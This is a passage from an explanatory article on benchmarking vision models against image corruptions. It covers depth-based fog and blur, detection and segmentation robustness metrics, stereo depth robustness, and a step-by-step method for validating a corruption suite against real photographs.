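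At pixel $x$, $R(x)$ is the original colour, $A$ is the colour of the light that the fog scatters, $d(x)$ is the distance to the object, and $\beta$ is the thickness of the fog. A fraction $t(x)$ of the object's light reaches the camera. With $\beta=0.02$ per metre, 82% of the light from a car 10 metres away gets through, so the car remains easy to see. A car 100 metres away almost vanishes because only 14% of its light gets through.

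Blur also depends on distance. For a focus error, the program splits the scene into layers by depth, keeps one sharp, blurs the others according to their distance from it, and recombines them. For camera shake, it turns the picture into a cloud of points in space, moves a virtual camera along a short path, fills the gaps that appear behind objects, and blends the resulting views. Near objects then smear more than distant ones, as they do in a real photograph.

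ImageNet has no depth maps, so Kar and colleagues used another network to estimate depth. On indoor scenes with known depth, a model's errors on images distorted using estimated depth correlated at 0.79 with its errors on images distorted using true depth. They also matched the strengths of the new distortions to the 2D ones, using a standard measure of image similarity, so that a difference in error would not simply come from stronger distortion.

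The extra realism changes which training looks effective. Kar and colleagues trained a network to estimate surface normals, the directions in which surfaces face, and measured its error in three versions (lower is better):

| Test | Ordinary training | With flat corruptions | With flat and depth-based corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat corruptions | 6.43 | 5.78 | 5.32 |
| Depth-based corruptions | 6.13 | 5.94 | 5.42 |
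| Focus blur made in After Effects | 7.84 | 6.50 | 4.94 |
| Ordinary photographs (error in degrees) | 24.42 | 23.67 | 24.65 |

Training on flat corruptions lowers the error on flat corruptions by 10% but on depth-based ones by only 3%. Similarly, ANT beats AugMix on ImageNet-C, but the two are about equal on ImageNet-3DCC, the ImageNet version of the depth-based test. Adding AugMix to DeepAugment also helps much less on ImageNet-3DCC than on ImageNet-C.

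The evidence that depth-based corruptions are closer to reality is weaker. Kar and colleagues compared their focus blur with 200 pictures made in Adobe After Effects, a professional effects program, and found a correlation of 0.80 between a model's errors on the two, well above the figures for flat defocus blur. But After Effects pictures are synthetic too. The network that improved greatly on them had also trained on depth-based focus blur, so it had already seen this kind of distortion. Depth-based fog might well track ACDC's real fog better than flat fog, but the After Effects comparison covers only focus blur.

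### Detection, segmentation and depth

A detector draws a box around each object and names it. Its usual score is average precision (AP), which rises when the detector finds more of the objects and raises fewer false alarms. Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, applied ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions to three detection datasets. Their mean performance under corruption (mPC) is the plain mean of the detector's scores over all types and levels, with no reference model. Dividing it by the clean score gives the relative performance under corruption (rPC), the share of clean performance that the detector keeps. For the detector Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 inside, the results were:

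| Dataset | Clean score | mPC | rPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | 80.5 | 48.6 | 60.4% |
| COCO | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50.2% |
| Cityscapes | 36.4 | 12.2 | 33.4% |

The same type of detector keeps nearly twice as large a share on PASCAL VOC as on Cityscapes, which has many small objects. A developer therefore can't carry an rPC over from one dataset to another. (PASCAL VOC also uses a more lenient form of AP.)

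The rPC can also rise when the number of points lost barely changes. When Michaelis and colleagues replaced the ResNet-50 inside the COCO detector with a much larger network, the clean score rose to 41.3 and the mPC to 23.4. Both detectors lose about 18 points, but the rPC rises from 50.2% to 56.6%. As with AlexNet and ResNet-50, which model looks more robust depends on whether one measures the points lost or the share of the clean score kept.

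Michaelis and colleagues also report that models that scored better on their benchmark did better in rain, snow and fog. The rain and snow images come from real driving videos, but the fog images come from Foggy Cityscapes, which adds simulated fog to clear photographs.

Tasks that involve position have a problem that classification doesn't. Blur leaves the label "car" correct, but it can make the edge of the car uncertain. *Improved Handling of Motion Blur in Online Object Detection* (2020) notes that the corrupted version of COCO still uses the original boxes. A detector can then lose points for a box that fits the smeared car reasonably well.

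In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, Kamann and Rother adapt the Corruption Error to segmentation. They replace the error with the degradation, $D=1-\mathrm{mIoU}$, and call the result the Corruption Degradation.

Of the DeepLabv3+ models tested, the one that does best on clean Cityscapes pictures uses the Xception-71 network. Its mIoU is 78.6% on clean pictures and 64.1% in fog. A version built on the small network MobileNet-V2 scores 72.0% and 47.4%. Corruption Degradation divides the larger model's degradation in fog (100% minus mIoU) by that of the small reference model, which gives 35.9/52.6, or 68%. The relative version first subtracts each model's degradation on clean pictures, which gives 14.5/24.6, or 59%.

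Kamann and Rother found ImageNet-C's distortions unrealistic and added some of their own. Their lens blur, computed with optical design software, gets stronger towards the edges of the picture. It lowers the Xception-71 model's mIoU from 78.6% to 76.4%, while ordinary Gaussian blur lowers it to 60.4%. Their camera noise is strongest in dark areas, the opposite of speckle noise. The model scores 50.2% with this camera noise, 41.2% with speckle noise and 14.9% with Gaussian noise. Kamann and Rother didn't match the strengths of these distortions, so the realistic versions may be easier only because they are milder. But the blur from a real lens may be just as mild, in which case the standard blur levels exaggerate the danger from lens faults.

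In stereo depth estimation, a model compares pictures from two cameras side by side and estimates how far each point shifts between them. This shift, called the disparity, is larger for nearer points. Models are scored by end-point error, the average difference in pixels between the predicted and true disparity. In *DISPBENCH*, Agnihotri, Ansari and colleagues (2025) tested four models on computer-generated scenes. The average error was below 10 pixels on clean images, but noise raised it to as much as 100 pixels, which makes the depth estimate useless.

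They also checked whether errors on corrupted computer-generated scenes predict errors on corrupted photographs from KITTI, a real driving dataset, and found no correlation. They conclude that driving simulators can't be used for such tests. That conclusion is too strong, because only two models were available for both datasets, and each had a separate version trained on each dataset. Still, the result is a reason to corrupt real photographs from the intended use rather than rendered images.

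### Checking a suite against pictures from the intended use

These results don't show whether ImageNet-C will rank models correctly for a particular camera, but a team can check with a few hundred of its own photographs. Results on photographs taken by blind people suggest that the main precaution is to separate errors caused by image flaws from errors caused by unfamiliar content.

1. **Collect.** Take photographs as they arrive from the intended use, without picking out striking failures. Aim for about 400 with flaws and 400 without.
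2. **Label.** Have at least two people name the object and list the flaws in each photograph. Put each photograph in only one of the two groups, and set aside those on which people disagree.
3. **Match.** For every common flaw, write down the closest corruption in the suite. Flaws without a counterpart, such as bad framing, need a new distortion or a separate test.
4. **Corrupt the team's own good photographs.** Apply the matching corruptions to the 400 photographs without flaws. The objects, scenes and camera then stay the same, and only the damage is artificial. Choose the severity levels that look most like the real flaws.
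5. **Run varied models.** Test eight or more, including an ordinary network, a larger one and some with robustness training. A set that differs only in size will make almost any test look predictive.
6. **Compare.** Rank the models by their errors on the artificially damaged photographs and on the really damaged ones, and compute the rank correlation. Then do the same with their errors on the undamaged photographs. The suite is only useful if it predicts better than the undamaged photographs do.
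7. **Look at each flaw.** A good overall correlation can hide a failure like the one for fog in the street scenes.

With 400 photographs, small differences between models mean little, but comparing two models photograph by photograph helps. Suppose that only model A is right on 40 photographs, only model B is right on 20, and the two agree in being right or wrong on the other 340. Model A leads by 20 photographs, or 5 points. The standard error of that lead is

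$$\frac{1}{400}\sqrt{40+20-\frac{(40-20)^2}{400}}\approx 1.9\text{ points},$$

so the lead is probably real. If the team had tested the models on two separate sets of 400, with error rates around 40%, the standard error would be about 3.5 points and the same lead could easily be chance.

If the synthetic suite and the real photographs rank the models the same way, the team can use the suite for everyday development and save the photographs for occasional checks. It should not tune any model on those photographs. If the rankings differ, the team should choose its model by the photographs, even though there are few of them, and repeat the comparison whenever the camera or the users change.
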